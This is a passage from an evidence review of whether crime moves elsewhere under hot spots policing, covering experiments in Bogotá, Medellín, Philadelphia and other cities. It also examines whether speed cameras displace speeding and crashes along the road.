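These numbers are standardized effect sizes, on a scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. When a study had crime counts, Braga and colleagues calculated the effect size by multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. Reversing this calculation converts an effect of 0.086 to an odds ratio of about 1.17, or roughly 14% less crime in the surrounding streets than there would otherwise have been. This is approximate because some of the effect sizes came from other statistics. The table puts the reviews' averages on the same scale.

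| Estimate | Fall in crime at treated places | Fall in crime nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers and colleagues, most favourable results | 28% | 12% |
| Bowers and colleagues, least favourable results | 13% | 4% (could be chance) |
| Braga and colleagues | 21% | 14% |

A 14% fall is surprisingly large for streets where the police did nothing new. If those streets together had twice as much crime as the hot spot, the police would be preventing more crimes outside the hot spot than inside it. That could be true, but the same pattern would appear if police had often started their programmes in districts where crime was about to fall anyway.

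Random assignment is the best protection against that error. The five randomized experiments in the review by Bowers and colleagues had an average odds ratio of 1.15 in their catchment areas, which means about 13% less crime. This makes diffusion harder to dismiss as a mistake, although five experiments are not many.

Published studies may also overstate the benefits of prevention. Among the studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed, the average effect at hot spots was 0.200 in journal articles but 0.060 in theses, reports and other work outside journals. They included both kinds, which helps limit this bias. Bowers and colleagues relied almost entirely on published work. When they used a statistical method to adjust for unpublished studies that seemed to be missing, their more favourable estimate for catchment areas fell from 1.15 to 1.10.

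The four reviews share many studies and some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be. Guerette and Bowers worked on two of the reviews. Weisburd helped to coin the term "diffusion of benefits", led the Jersey City study and co-wrote the 2014 review. Braga and colleagues disclose that Braga carried out three of the evaluations in their review. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

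### Hours when nobody is watching

A few of the studies that Braga and colleagues list tested whether crime moved to hours without enforcement. In Philadelphia, marked police cars patrolled small areas where software had predicted crime. Property crime fell by 31%, and it appeared to stay lower for the eight hours after each shift.

When police in Newark, New Jersey, patrolled an area intensively on foot, shootings and aggravated assaults seemed to fall in the hours without patrols and on nearby streets, while robberies seemed to move to those hours and streets. Of these crimes, robbery is the one people commit for money, so this fits the idea that harm moves when the motive for it remains.

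In the Swedish city of Malmö, assaults in a nightlife district fell while staff were watching the CCTV feeds and rose when they weren't. Neither change was statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence of displacement.

### Cities where crime seems to have moved

Braga and colleagues also record several clear exceptions to the general trend. In Sacramento, California, researchers randomly assigned extra patrols to 21 of 42 hot spots for three months. Serious crimes and calls to the police both fell at the patrolled hot spots, but there was evidence that both had moved into the surrounding two blocks.

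In Jacksonville, Florida, researchers randomly assigned 83 violent crime hot spots to problem-oriented policing, saturation patrols or ordinary policing. Problem-oriented policing cut street violence by 33%, but some crime seems to have moved to areas within 500 feet of the treated places. The saturation patrols had no significant effect on crime. The apparent displacement under problem-oriented policing is evidence against concluding from the averages that it is the safer choice.

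During a seven-week surge of patrols in Camden, New Jersey, violence, burglary and drug crime seemed to fall in the surrounding blocks as well, but vehicle crime seemed to move into them.

Of the 40 tests with an effect size, only the test of Philadelphia's foot patrols showed statistically significant displacement, and those patrols still prevented more violence than they displaced. Many of the other studies, however, may have had too few crimes or too small a catchment area to detect displacement. The worst result came from Bogotá, where the estimated rise in property crime around the patrolled streets was larger than the fall on them.

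## Whether crime studies could have detected displacement

Most of the studies in those reviews reported no displacement. Little crime may have moved, or the researchers may have had no realistic chance of detecting displacement. Which is more likely depends on how they measured it and how much crime there was to move.

### The displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It needs only six crime counts, one before and one after the intervention for each of a target area (A), a buffer zone around it (B) and a control area (C).

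WDQ = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (A after ÷ C after − A before ÷ C before)

Dividing by the control area's crimes removes any trend that all three areas share. Suppose crimes in the target fall from 200 to 140, crimes in the buffer rise from 100 to 110, and the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010, the denominator is 0.140 − 0.200 = −0.060, and the quotient is about −0.17. The target had 60 fewer crimes and the buffer had 10 more, so about a sixth of the crime removed from the target moved to the buffer, and the net effect is 50 fewer crimes.

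A negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates diffusion. A quotient below −1 means the harm in the buffer outweighs the gain in the target, and one above 1 means the buffer improved more than the target did. These interpretations are valid only if crime in the target fell. If crime rose in both the target and the buffer, the quotient would be positive and look like diffusion.

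*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied the quotient to the rebuilding of run-down housing estates in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. The Washington results suggested diffusion, while the Milwaukee results were mixed. Cahill recommends the method because it is simple, but stresses that it is only descriptive, since it does not show how much of a change could be due to chance.

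That is a serious limitation. If crimes happen independently of each other, a yearly count of about 100 typically varies by about 10 in either direction, and the difference between two such counts varies by about 14. The buffer's rise from 100 to 110 is therefore quite likely to be due to chance. The choice of control area matters just as much. With the same target and buffer figures, the quotient would be 0 if crime in the control area had risen by 10% instead of staying level, and −0.5 if it had fallen by 10%.

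### Where researchers look

A catchment area can be too small to detect displacement. Most hot spots studies have looked for it within one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres, but a burglar with a car could go further. Dell (2015) found that when Mexico stepped up enforcement against drug trafficking, the trade moved to nearby municipalities, which a study with a two-block catchment area would have missed.

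A larger buffer creates a different problem, because chance variation can hide the displaced crimes. Suppose all 60 crimes in the example had moved into the buffer. If the buffer usually had 100 crimes a year, a rise to 160 would be obvious. But if it were large enough to have 1,000, the difference between two yearly counts would typically vary by about 45 through chance alone, so a rise of 60 could easily go unnoticed. Real crime counts vary more than this, since one active burglar can account for dozens of offences.

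Santiago Tobón, a researcher on a large policing experiment in Bogotá, gives a similar example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. In his example, police treat 50 hot spots that had 10 crimes each, and crime there disappears. All 500 crimes move to neighbouring streets, but each hot spot has 20 of these, so each street gains only half a crime on average. A researcher would measure the fall of 10 crimes per hot spot very precisely, but would probably find no statistically significant change on the neighbouring streets. The researcher might then report that no crime had moved, even though the total number of crimes was unchanged.

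Most experiments have been far too small to detect displacement. The Bogotá researchers report that the median hot spots study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and they calculate that a single experiment of that size can't reliably detect even fairly large effects on nearby streets.

### Contaminated comparison streets

Researchers estimate what would have happened without extra patrols by looking at streets that didn't get them. If crime moves onto those streets, the estimated benefit is too large. Suppose a patrolled street and a comparison street would each have had 10 crimes, and the patrol moves two from the first to the second. The totals are now 8 and 12, so the patrol seems to have prevented four crimes when it prevented none. If the patrol instead reduces crime on the comparison street too, which is called diffusion, it looks less effective than it was.

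In *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) simulated this problem on a map of US counties. They gave an imaginary policy to 200 random counties. It changed the outcome by 5 units in those counties, and by 1.2 units per treated neighbour in every county bordering them. They then analysed the results as if the policy reached only counties whose centres were within 30 km of a treated one.

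Under that assumption, the analysis missed 89% of the untreated counties that the policy had affected. The estimated effect on treated counties was only about 7% too small, but the estimated average effect across all counties was less than half its true size. So a study can get the effect on treated places nearly right and still be badly wrong about the net effect. In this simulation the benefits spread to untreated counties, but if harm had moved there instead, the same mistake would have made the policy look better than it was.

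Celli and colleagues also forecast each county's outcome from its own past, without using comparison counties. The forecasts were about right on average, but a single estimate could be off by most of the effect's true size, because a shock that hits every county in the same year looks like an effect of the policy.

### Crimes that nobody reports

Police records omit most crimes. In a survey of about 24,000 people in Bogotá, about 27% of victims said they had reported the crime, and another 9% said they had tried and failed. For most offences, a victim had to go to one of 19 police stations to file a formal report.

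This can hide displacement if thieves move from busy shopping streets to places where victims rarely go to the police. It can also distort the results on the patrolled streets, because people may report more crimes when an officer is nearby. The Bogotá researchers found that people on patrolled streets were no more likely than others to say they would report a future crime. That is reassuring, but the finding is about intentions, and it doesn't help much with the tens of thousands of nearby streets that nobody surveyed.

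### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman, Green and colleagues tried to solve several of these problems by running a very large experiment in Bogotá. Their final account is *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021). Many of the details below come from an earlier version, a 2017 working paper that they revised in 2018.

Between 2012 and 2015, about 2% of the city's 136,984 street segments accounted for all of its murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes. The researchers used crime records and advice from local police to choose 1,919 segments with moderate to very high crime. They randomly assigned 756 of these to extra patrols for eight months in 2016. Officers visited each of the 756 about six times a day, for about 15 minutes each time. These segments received about 77 more minutes of patrol a day than the other chosen segments, which received 92. The city also sent crews to repair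 lights and clear rubbish on 201 segments, 75 of which were also getting the extra patrols.

Bogotá hired no more officers, so the extra patrol time on treated street segments came from other segments. But each patrol team covered about 130 segments and had at most two to treat, so each of the others lost only about a minute a day. The extra patrols did not lead to more arrests, which makes Bogotá a purer test of monitoring than Jersey City, where police may have reduced crime near the targeted areas by jailing people who worked in both places.

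To look for displacement, the researchers sorted the untreated segments into three bands: within 250 metres of a treated segment, 250 to 500 metres away, and further out. They found no significant difference between the two outer bands, so they combined them into a comparison group for the inner one.

Even in a city this large, few streets were far enough from the extra patrols to serve as a clean comparison. Of the 1,163 chosen segments that did not get extra patrols, only 164 were more than 500 metres from one that did. Streets in the crowded centre would have been near a treated segment under almost any random assignment, while streets on the outskirts rarely would have been. If the centre has more crime anyway, comparing near streets with far ones would show "displacement" even if the patrols did nothing. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to streets that had ended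 up in a distance band that was unlikely for their location.

They also couldn't use the standard formulas for statistical uncertainty, because neighbouring streets tended to fall in the same band. They used randomization inference instead. A computer repeats the random draw thousands of times and each time calculates the "effect" of the imaginary patrols on the crimes that really happened. The results show how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If 11% of the repeated draws give a difference at least as big as the real one, the p-value is 0.11.

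Reported crime fell by about 13% on street segments that received extra patrols, or a tenth of a crime per segment over eight months, but this could easily be chance. On segments within 250 metres of a patrolled one, it rose by an estimated 0.019 crimes per segment (p = 0.108). That is one extra crime for every 53 segments in eight months, too few for a resident or police officer to notice, but across all 52,095 nearby segments it adds up to about 990 crimes.

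The table shows the working paper's estimates for the whole city, combining the effects of patrols and city services on treated and nearby streets.

| Reported crime | Estimated change over eight months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +1,015 | −742 to +2,582 |
| Property crime | +1,384 | −122 to +2,681 |
| Violent crime | −369 | −1,086 to +287 |
| Homicide and sexual assault only | −86 | −227 to +48 |

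All four intervals include zero, although the rise in property crime is significant at the looser 10% level.

The published article is more cautious about the benefits. It finds no meaningful or statistically significant reduction in crime from the two programmes, and rules out a citywide fall of more than 2%. The working paper reported a 57% fall on the 75 segments that got both patrols and city services. The published figure is 45.6%, according to a summary in *Micro Places* from CEBCP, George Mason University's policing research centre. The estimated fall in homicides and sexual assaults went from 7% in the working paper to about 5% in the article, by Tobón's account. An intermediate version, *Hotspot interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2018), gave 8%, with a warning that the estimate depended on assumptions about how far crime moves.

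### How much of the rise could be displacement?

Most of the estimated rise of 1,000 crimes is probably chance or some remaining bias. The working paper's highest estimate is that the two programmes prevented about 100 crimes on the treated segments, and the estimate falls to none overall when the analysis allows patrols and city services to reinforce each other. Displacing 100 crimes could not add 1,000 elsewhere unless the offenders who moved committed far more crimes than before.

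Blattman and colleagues' experiment was by far the largest of its kind, but it could not have distinguished complete displacement of the crimes it prevented from no displacement. If all 100 prevented crimes had moved to nearby streets, each street would have gained about 0.002 crimes. Blattman and colleagues note that most of their estimates for nearby streets were just below the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, and those estimates add up to about 1,000 crimes, about ten times the number prevented.

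The Bogotá experiment provides stronger evidence about diffusion. The average result in the review by Braga and colleagues implies about 14% less crime around a hot spot. Ordinary streets in Bogotá had about 0.33 reported crimes each during the experiment, so a 14% fall on 52,095 streets would have meant roughly 2,400 fewer crimes. The confidence interval extends only to 742 fewer. Benefits of that size did not reach every street within 250 metres, though they might have reached the next block. The evidence is less clear on a broader index of insecurity that includes the citizen survey, where the average from an earlier edition of the review is just inside Bogotá's 90% interval.

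The analysis also depended on a rule the researchers set before the experiment. They would ignore spillovers if streets within 250 metres did not differ from those further away at the 10% level. The result was so close to this threshold that, they acknowledge, slight changes could have forced them to leave spillovers out of their main analysis. They now think the rule was a mistake, because an effect can be too uncertain to pass such a test and still be large enough to cancel the direct benefits.

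### Property crime and violent crime

Blattman and colleagues also think that crime is more likely to move when the motive lasts, which would explain why property crime seemed to move in Bogotá and violent crime did not. Two drunk men who would have fought outside a bar may have no reason to fight once the moment has passed. City officials estimated that 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015 came from fights, compared with 12% from contract killings and 5% from violent robberies. Drunk drivers who detour around a checkpoint also fit the theory, since they still have to get home.

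The difference between the results for property and violent crime in Bogotá was statistically significant in the working paper, more clearly so than either result on its own. But the researchers tested several types of crime without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a false positive more likely.

In *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, Zhong (2024) developed another test of whether patrols affect nearby streets, reanalyzed the data with it, and came to the opposite conclusion. Like the original analysis, the test repeats the random draw many times, but each comparison uses only streets that had no extra patrols in either the real draw or the simulated one. This keeps the direct effect of patrols out of the test. Zhong found signs that violent crime had moved, significant only at the 10% level, and no significant displacement of property crime.

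Zhong tested whether patrols affected nearby streets at all, while Blattman and colleagues estimated a total, so their results could differ without either being wrong. But if the same data can support either pattern, they are weak evidence for the theory of lasting motives. The theory is still plausible, mainly because of other evidence, such as that on Italian bank robbers and robberies in Newark.

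Studies classify crimes differently, which makes it harder to compare cities. Blattman and colleagues count a violent robbery as a property crime because the robber wants money, while many American studies count it as a violent crime. The same behaviour could therefore be reported as violent crime moving in one city and property crime moving in another.

### Medellín

Medellín, Colombia, ran a similar experiment a year earlier. *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment* (Collazos, García and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned 384 of 967 hot spots to extra patrols for six months. According to a later reanalysis, *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026), patrol time on those streets rose from about 60 minutes a day to at least 105, in seven 15-minute visits.

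Collazos and colleagues found no evidence of displacement. Car thefts fell on the patrolled streets and in nearby hot spots, and assaults fell on nearby streets that were not hot spots. They estimate that car thefts fell about 11% across the city. Car theft is a property crime with an obvious financial motive, so the theory of lasting motives would predict the opposite.

The patrols had no direct effect on crimes other than car theft, though, and it's hard to see why assaults would fall near the patrols but not where the officers were. Five types of crime on three sets of streets make 15 comparisons, so even if patrols did nothing, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The fall in car theft is more convincing because it appeared both on the patrolled streets and nearby.

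Collazos and colleagues conclude that the effects of hot spots policing depend on local crime and police capacity. Medellín has about 60% more police per person than Bogotá, but its organized gangs have a lot of power in poorer neighbourhoods, and a few extra patrols may not worry them much.

### Philadelphia's foot patrols

The clearest case of displacement in a randomized policing experiment is from Philadelphia. In the summer of 2009, police there patrolled 60 violent crime hot spots on foot, while another 60 served as controls. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2011) estimated that the patrols prevented 90 violent crimes but displaced 37 to the surrounding streets, a net reduction of 53. Their measure of violent crime included robbery, so this result may not conflict with the theory of lasting motives.

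Sorg and colleagues (2013) examined what happened after the patrols ended. The hot spots showed no lasting benefit compared with the control areas. The displacement also faded within three months, and Sorg and colleagues suggest that the offenders had returned to their old streets.

This follow-up strengthens the case that crime had moved, because an unrelated rise in crime on the surrounding streets would be unlikely to end when the patrols did. It also shows that a study's timing matters, since a researcher who started counting a few months later would have found neither a benefit nor displacement.

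### Two readings of Buenos Aires

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found no displacement from the guarded blocks in Buenos Aires. The government had placed the guards in response to terrorism, regardless of how much car theft those blocks had, so the change worked as a natural experiment. Di Tella and Schargrodsky concluded that visible police strongly deter car theft, but only on the block where they stand.

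Donohue, Ho and Leahy later reanalysed the same data and argued that much of the theft may have moved instead. Both readings can fit the data because displacement would be hard to detect. On a regular grid, a block has 24 others within two blocks, counting diagonals. If thefts on the guarded block fell by 75% and all of them moved evenly onto the other 24, each would have only about 3% more thefts than before. Thieves could also have driven further, to the blocks the researchers used for comparison. That would exaggerate the guards' effect and understate any increase in theft on the nearby blocks.

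Celli and colleagues chose Buenos Aires as a test case because it is hard to identify blocks that the guards could not have affected. The natural experiment is good evidence that a guard outside a building prevents car theft there, but it can't show where the thieves went.

### The case for trusting the reviews

Hot spots researchers reasonably reply that one small study can easily miss displacement, but dozens of small studies should not keep finding slight improvements in nearby areas if crime usually moves there. Blattman and colleagues accept that the studies have much more statistical power together than separately, and that on balance they point towards diffusion. Braga and colleagues included the Bogotá study in their review, described the displacement there as modest, and still found diffusion on average.

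In the United States, Dallas has run a hot spots programme as part of a plan lasting several years, much longer than most experiments. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that violent crime in the city's hot spots fell by 11% in the first year, again with no sign that it had moved elsewhere.

The Bogotá researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at the segments with the most crime, where extra patrols alone still brought no clear reduction. This addresses another possible objection, that the study did not really test hot spots policing. Only some of its 1,919 segments had enough crime to count as hot spots in an American study, and a few had almost no reported crime. The patrols weren't unusually light either, since the treated segments had almost three hours of police time a day, about the same as in a well-known experiment in Minneapolis.

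The reviews make it very unlikely that most crime moves to the next block or two, because 40 tests would have shown some sign of it. But pooling studies reduces only random error. If nearly all of them measure crime only within two blocks, the average of 40 is no more informative about the third block than a single study would be. Pooling doesn't make them more informative about unreported crime either. A modest share of crime may therefore still move half a kilometre or more, to places where it has hardly ever been measurable.

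### A better design

Blattman and colleagues say that measuring the true citywide effect would take a randomized trial across cities. A cheaper alternative would be to randomize districts far enough apart that few offenders would travel between them, then count all the crime in each district, on both patrolled and unpatrolled streets. Any crime that moved within a district would still be in the total, so researchers could measure the net effect without guessing how far offenders go.

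Crime studies could look for displacement by adding a second random draw, a method that Celli and colleagues trace to Hudgens and Halloran (2008). Researchers would randomly assign districts to receive extra patrols at none, a quarter or three-quarters of their hot spots, then randomly choose which hot spots to patrol. They could then compare an unpatrolled street in a heavily patrolled district with a similar street in a district with no extra patrols. If crime moves, the first street should have more of it. *Finite-Sample Valid Randomization Tests for Monotone Spillover Effects* (2025) develops a formal test from the same idea and applies it to streets in Medellín, where displacement would mean that a street has more crime when more of its neighbours are treated.

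Varying the coverage would also test whether displacement does the most damage when only a small share of targets have protection, as the evidence on car immobilisers suggested.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose crime in a district normally changes by about 10% from year to year for unrelated reasons, and the patrols reduce the total by 5%. A trial would need about 63 districts with patrols and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Few cities have that many districts, so several cities would have to take part. The patrols would also have to prevent a lot of crime on the streets they cover, or, as in Bogotá, there would be too little displaced crime to detect. Researchers would need to survey victims throughout each district, including on streets without the patrols, because most displaced crimes would probably never appear in police records.

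## How drivers behave around a single speed camera

Drivers who brake for a speed camera are still on the same road a few seconds later, so researchers can measure their speed at the camera and beyond it without relying on anyone to report an offence. Displaced crime is harder to track. A burglar who leaves a patrolled street could go almost anywhere, so researchers often don't know where to look.

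Unlike the offender in the stay-move-stop model, drivers also don't have to choose between speeding in one place and speeding in another. Someone who slows down for a new camera was already free to speed on the next kilometre, so the camera moves speeding there only if it gives drivers a new reason to go fast. The obvious reason is to make up lost time, but a driver who slows from 120 km/h to 110 over 400 metres and speeds up again over the next 400 loses only about a second.

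Speeding has moved only if speeds beyond the camera rise above their level before it was installed, not if they just return to that level. An increase in crashes away from the camera isn't enough to show this. Drivers could be speeding up, but they could also be braking suddenly before the camera or taking a more dangerous road to avoid it.

### Braking and recovery

*The effect evaluation of traffic safety measures* (De Pauw, 2015) describes a study by Liu and colleagues of seven camera sites in Nanjing, China. Drivers braked suddenly about 300 to 400 metres before the camera and had returned to their initial speed about 300 to 400 metres after it. The cameras had no effect on speed a kilometre away in either direction.

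De Pauw and colleagues measured speeds further down the road on two Flemish motorways with a 120 km/h limit. They took measurements at five points for one week before the authorities installed a camera and one week 10 to 18 months afterwards. To remove general trends, they subtracted the change at comparison sites at least 15 km away. They left out busy periods, when traffic would have limited drivers' speeds. The table gives the change in average speed they attribute to each camera.

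| Measuring point | Brasschaat (km/h) | Boutersem (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 km before the camera | +2.8 | −1.4 |
| At the information sign, 250 to 700 m before | +3.0 | −4.3 |
| At the camera | −4.3 | −8.4 |
| 1 km after | +3.1 | −2.6 |
| 3.3 to 3.8 km after | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Both columns show the V shape of the kangaroo effect. At the camera, the share of drivers over the limit fell from 14% to 3% at Brasschaat and from 40% to 12% at Boutersem. Most of the effect had gone a kilometre past the camera. Boutersem still had a small halo there, but it had disappeared by the last measurement point.

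Speeds at Brasschaat rose by 3.1 km/h a kilometre after the camera, but they rose by nearly as much 3 km before it, where drivers had no lost time to make up. Something other than displacement therefore probably raised speeds on that road. Relative to the change at the first measuring point, speeds fell by about 7 km/h at the camera at both sites, and a kilometre later they were 0.3 km/h higher at Brasschaat and 1.2 km/h lower at Boutersem. This suggests that drivers returned to roughly their old speed after passing the camera.

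Two sites are too few to establish such small differences, though. After the same adjustment, speeds at the last point fell by 3 km/h at Brasschaat and rose by 1.4 km/h at Boutersem. The last two points at Brasschaat were also on Antwerp's busy ring road, where traffic was quite different from traffic at the camera.

### Whether drivers overcompensate

In Curitiba, Brazil, Amancio and colleagues followed individual cars instead of measuring traffic at fixed points. Volunteers drove their own cars with a GPS device that recorded their speed every second, while cameras filmed the driver and the road. The researchers discarded any trip on which traffic, a red light or a speed bump could have affected the driver's speed near a speed camera. They started with 32 drivers and 992 trips and ended with 13 drivers and 116 trips past 16 speed cameras, all on streets with a limit of 60 km/h.

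Drivers averaged 50.9 km/h before the camera, 50.2 km/h at the camera and 51.6 km/h after it, with the before and after speeds taken 100 to 150 metres away. Amancio and colleagues call this a compensation effect because the speed after the camera was significantly higher than the speed before it.

This is weak evidence of displacement, because the difference is only 0.7 km/h and most drivers were under the limit the whole time. Hills may also explain the difference, since 80 of the 116 trips passed cameras on downhill stretches. On flat streets, drivers slowed slightly at the camera and then returned to about their earlier speed. On uphill streets, they were fastest at the camera.

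The statistical tests treated each one-second reading as independent, although successive readings from the same car are nearly identical. This makes small differences look more certain than they are. The study also had no speed data from before the cameras were installed, so it can't show whether 51.6 km/h was faster than these drivers would have gone without them.

Amancio and colleagues list just one earlier study of urban cameras that used GPS data, from Poland. In that study, speeds fell by 26.7% on streets with a limit of 50 km/h, compared with 1.4% in Curitiba. The Curitiba drivers may have slowed less because they were already rarely speeding. GPS can trace a car's whole path, but only for people who carry a device, and people may drive more carefully when they know they are being recorded.

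*Do speed cameras reduce speeding in urban areas?* (2015) seems to support overcompensation more directly. It covers 8,565 vehicles in Belo Horizonte, another Brazilian city. Of the vehicles 200 metres past a camera, 40% were speeding, compared with 33.6% on roads without cameras. But authorities tend to put cameras on roads where many people speed, so the share speeding there could have been even higher before the cameras were installed.

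An American study by Retting and colleagues, which Amancio and colleagues summarize, found that speeding also fell on roads without cameras. After cameras were installed, the share of vehicles traveling more than 10 mph over the limit dropped by about 70% at sites with cameras and warning signs, 39% at sites with only the signs, and 16% at sites with neither. A general trend could explain the 16% drop, but displacement would have increased speeding at those sites.

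*Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* (Høye, 2014), a meta-analysis of 15 speed camera studies, indicated that drivers brake and accelerate around cameras, but found no adverse effect on speeds or crashes. There is therefore fairly good evidence that speeds soon return to about their old level, but poor evidence that they rise above it.

### Regression to the mean

Crashes are much rarer than speeding, and researchers can easily misread crash data because authorities choose camera sites for their bad records. Under the British rules of 2004, a site normally needed at least four collisions per kilometre involving death or serious injury in the previous three years (Tang, 2017, *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?*). Some sites reach that number partly through bad luck and tend to improve afterwards with or without a camera, an effect called regression to the mean.

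Suppose there are 1,000 one-kilometre stretches of road, all equally dangerous, with an average of two serious collisions every three years. In any three-year period, about 143 of them will have four or more by chance, and those 143 will average about 4.5. Over the next three years, they will average about two. If each of them gets a camera between the two periods, the cameras will appear to have cut serious collisions by 56% even if they had no effect. Real roads differ in how dangerous they are, so the distortion is normally smaller.

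The usual correction is the empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many crashes a site would have had without a camera:

expected crashes = w × average for similar roads + (1 − w) × the site's own record

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is larger when the site's own record is less reliable. If similar roads average two crashes, the site had five, and w is 0.6, the expected number of crashes is 3.2. A fall from five crashes to three would then be almost entirely regression to the mean.

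### Crashes near the camera and further away

Høye's meta-analysis found that cameras reduce crashes by about 20%, and that the effect fades with distance. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* reports that this effect is no longer statistically significant beyond 500 metres. Høye found no sign that regression to the mean had distorted the 20% figure, but warned that it may have exaggerated the 51% fall in fatal crashes.

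Tang's study covered 2,548 fixed cameras, more than 70% of those in Great Britain. It compared camera sites with places that would get a camera later, which are presumably more similar to camera sites than ordinary roads are. For example, if one site got a camera in 2000 and another in 2002, collisions at the second in 2000 and 2001 indicate what might have happened at the first without a camera. In the preferred analysis, which used only the three years before and after each installation, collisions within 500 metres of a camera fell by 20% and deaths by 58%. Tang's other analyses estimated that collisions fell by between 17% and 39%.

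Tang divided the road on both sides of each camera into 100-metre bands, out to 2 km, and estimated the camera's effect on yearly collisions and injuries separately for each band. The benefit was largest close to the camera and had disappeared by 700 metres. Beyond 1.5 km, collisions, serious injuries and deaths rose slightly, which Tang calls suggestive evidence that some drivers speed up after the camera.

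Tang shows this rise on a graph but gives no figure for its size. The graph marks estimates that are significant at the 10% level, which is a loose standard for 80 estimates (20 bands for each of four outcomes). About eight would reach that level by chance even if cameras had no effect.

The rise is also oddly far from the cameras. More than 70% of them enforced a limit of 30 mph (48 km/h), and driving 1.5 km at that speed takes nearly two minutes. In Nanjing, drivers had returned to their earlier speed within 400 metres. If drivers sped up to make up for lost time, crashes should increase much closer to the cameras.

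Even if the rise is real, it probably doesn't cancel the benefit. The bands between 1.5 and 2 km on both sides of a camera cover 1 km of road in total, the same length as the stretch within 500 metres, so the rise would have to be as large per kilometre as the fall near the camera. Tang describes it as much smaller. But the analysis stops at 2 km, and a rise a tenth as large per kilometre as the fall would cancel the benefit if it continued over 10 km of road.

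A more serious doubt concerns the size of the benefit near the camera. A site about to get a camera may be having the run of bad years that will qualify it for one, while a site that has just got a camera is returning to normal. Comparing the two could make cameras look more effective than they are.

When Tang added 694 sites that met the main crash criteria but never got a camera, the estimated fall in collisions shrank from 22% to 9%, or from 23% to 16% in a different statistical model. Tang thinks these lower figures understate the benefit, because authorities may have left out sites where they expected crashes to fall anyway. But the lower figures may be closer to the truth, since the added sites help to measure how much crashes fall through regression to the mean alone. The estimated fall in deaths was more robust, at 53% in the first model.

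In *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, Graham, Naik and colleagues modelled both which sites get a camera and how many collisions to expect at each site. The method works if either model is right. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* (2017) reports that the study compared 771 English camera sites with 4,787 other points and found about 30% fewer collisions at the camera sites.

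Other studies allow a rough check on the rise Tang found, although most report the total effect within a given distance, which can hide an increase further from the camera. The estimates below assume that crashes were evenly spread along the road before the cameras were installed.

- De Pauw cites a 2013 study by Li and colleagues, also of 771 English sites, in which injury crashes fell by 26% within 500 metres and 19% within 1 km. This implies a fall of about 12% between 500 metres and 1 km.
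- De Pauw also cites Hess's study of 38 cameras on major roads in the UK, in which injury crashes fell by 36% within 1 km and 20% within 2 km. This implies a fall of about 4% between 1 and 2 km.
- Høye (2014), in *Evaluation of the crash effects of speed cameras*, studied 223 Norwegian cameras. For those installed in 2004 or later, TØI's *Speed cameras reduce the number of severe accidents by half* reports that injury crashes fell by 32% on sections reaching 1 km past the camera and 9% on sections reaching 3 km. This implies a rise of about 4% between 1 and 3 km.

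These implied changes beyond 1 km are too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. In Norway, the number of people killed or severely injured also fell by 39% on the longer sections, which suggests that the cameras did not displace many of these casualties. The Norwegian study controlled for regression to the mean, according to *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015).

De Pauw's results for 65 cameras on Flemish roads other than motorways are closer to Tang's. Crashes with deaths or serious injuries fell by 29% within 500 metres of the camera, but De Pauw reports a tendency, and only a tendency, for crashes to increase between 500 metres and 1 km. De Pauw could not control for regression to the mean in this study.

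### Crashes caused by braking

De Pauw also used the empirical Bayes method to examine crashes around 26 cameras on Flemish motorways. There were 31% to 33% more injury crashes than expected between 1.2 km before the camera and 200 metres after it, and 17% to 21% fewer between 200 metres and 5 km after it. If drivers had been speeding dangerously after the camera, injury crashes should have increased on the second stretch.

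De Pauw blames sudden braking. The types of crash fit this explanation. Across the whole area, rear-end crashes with deaths or serious injuries rose by 55%, while injury crashes into roadside obstacles, which are often due to high speed, fell by 28%. If this explanation is right, the camera does cause some harm, but only just before the camera and at it. Over the full 6.2 km, there were 7% to 9% fewer injury crashes than expected, which could be due to chance.

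Crashes that only damaged vehicles also rose, by 55% on the first stretch, but most of that increase may have been unrelated to the cameras. Between 1.2 km and 200 metres before the camera sites, the yearly number of these crashes had already risen from 147 in 2003 to 248 in 2007, when only four of the 26 cameras were working, and it was 269 in 2011. The number hardly changed on the comparison motorways between 2003 and 2007, so something other than the cameras was probably causing more crashes near the camera sites.

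The increase in injury crashes is harder to dismiss, but De Pauw cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which injury crashes fell by 48% with motorway cameras in Arizona. That study followed the cameras for only eight months.

### Drivers who take another road

Some drivers may avoid a camera by choosing a different route. The reduced traffic would then lead to fewer crashes near the camera, but some of those crashes would happen on the other road instead. If that road was narrower or had more pedestrians, total harm could increase. Researchers could not detect these effects by measuring speeds only on the road with the camera.

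Tang tested for diversion by looking only at motorways and A-roads (Britain's other main roads), where drivers have fewer alternatives. Collisions within 500 metres of a camera still fell by 19% to 21%, so diverted traffic probably doesn't explain much of the benefit. However, Tang did not count crashes on the roads drivers might have taken instead. Høye concluded in a meta-analysis that crashes may move to other roads in some cases, but found no indication that this is common.

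### What happens when cameras are removed

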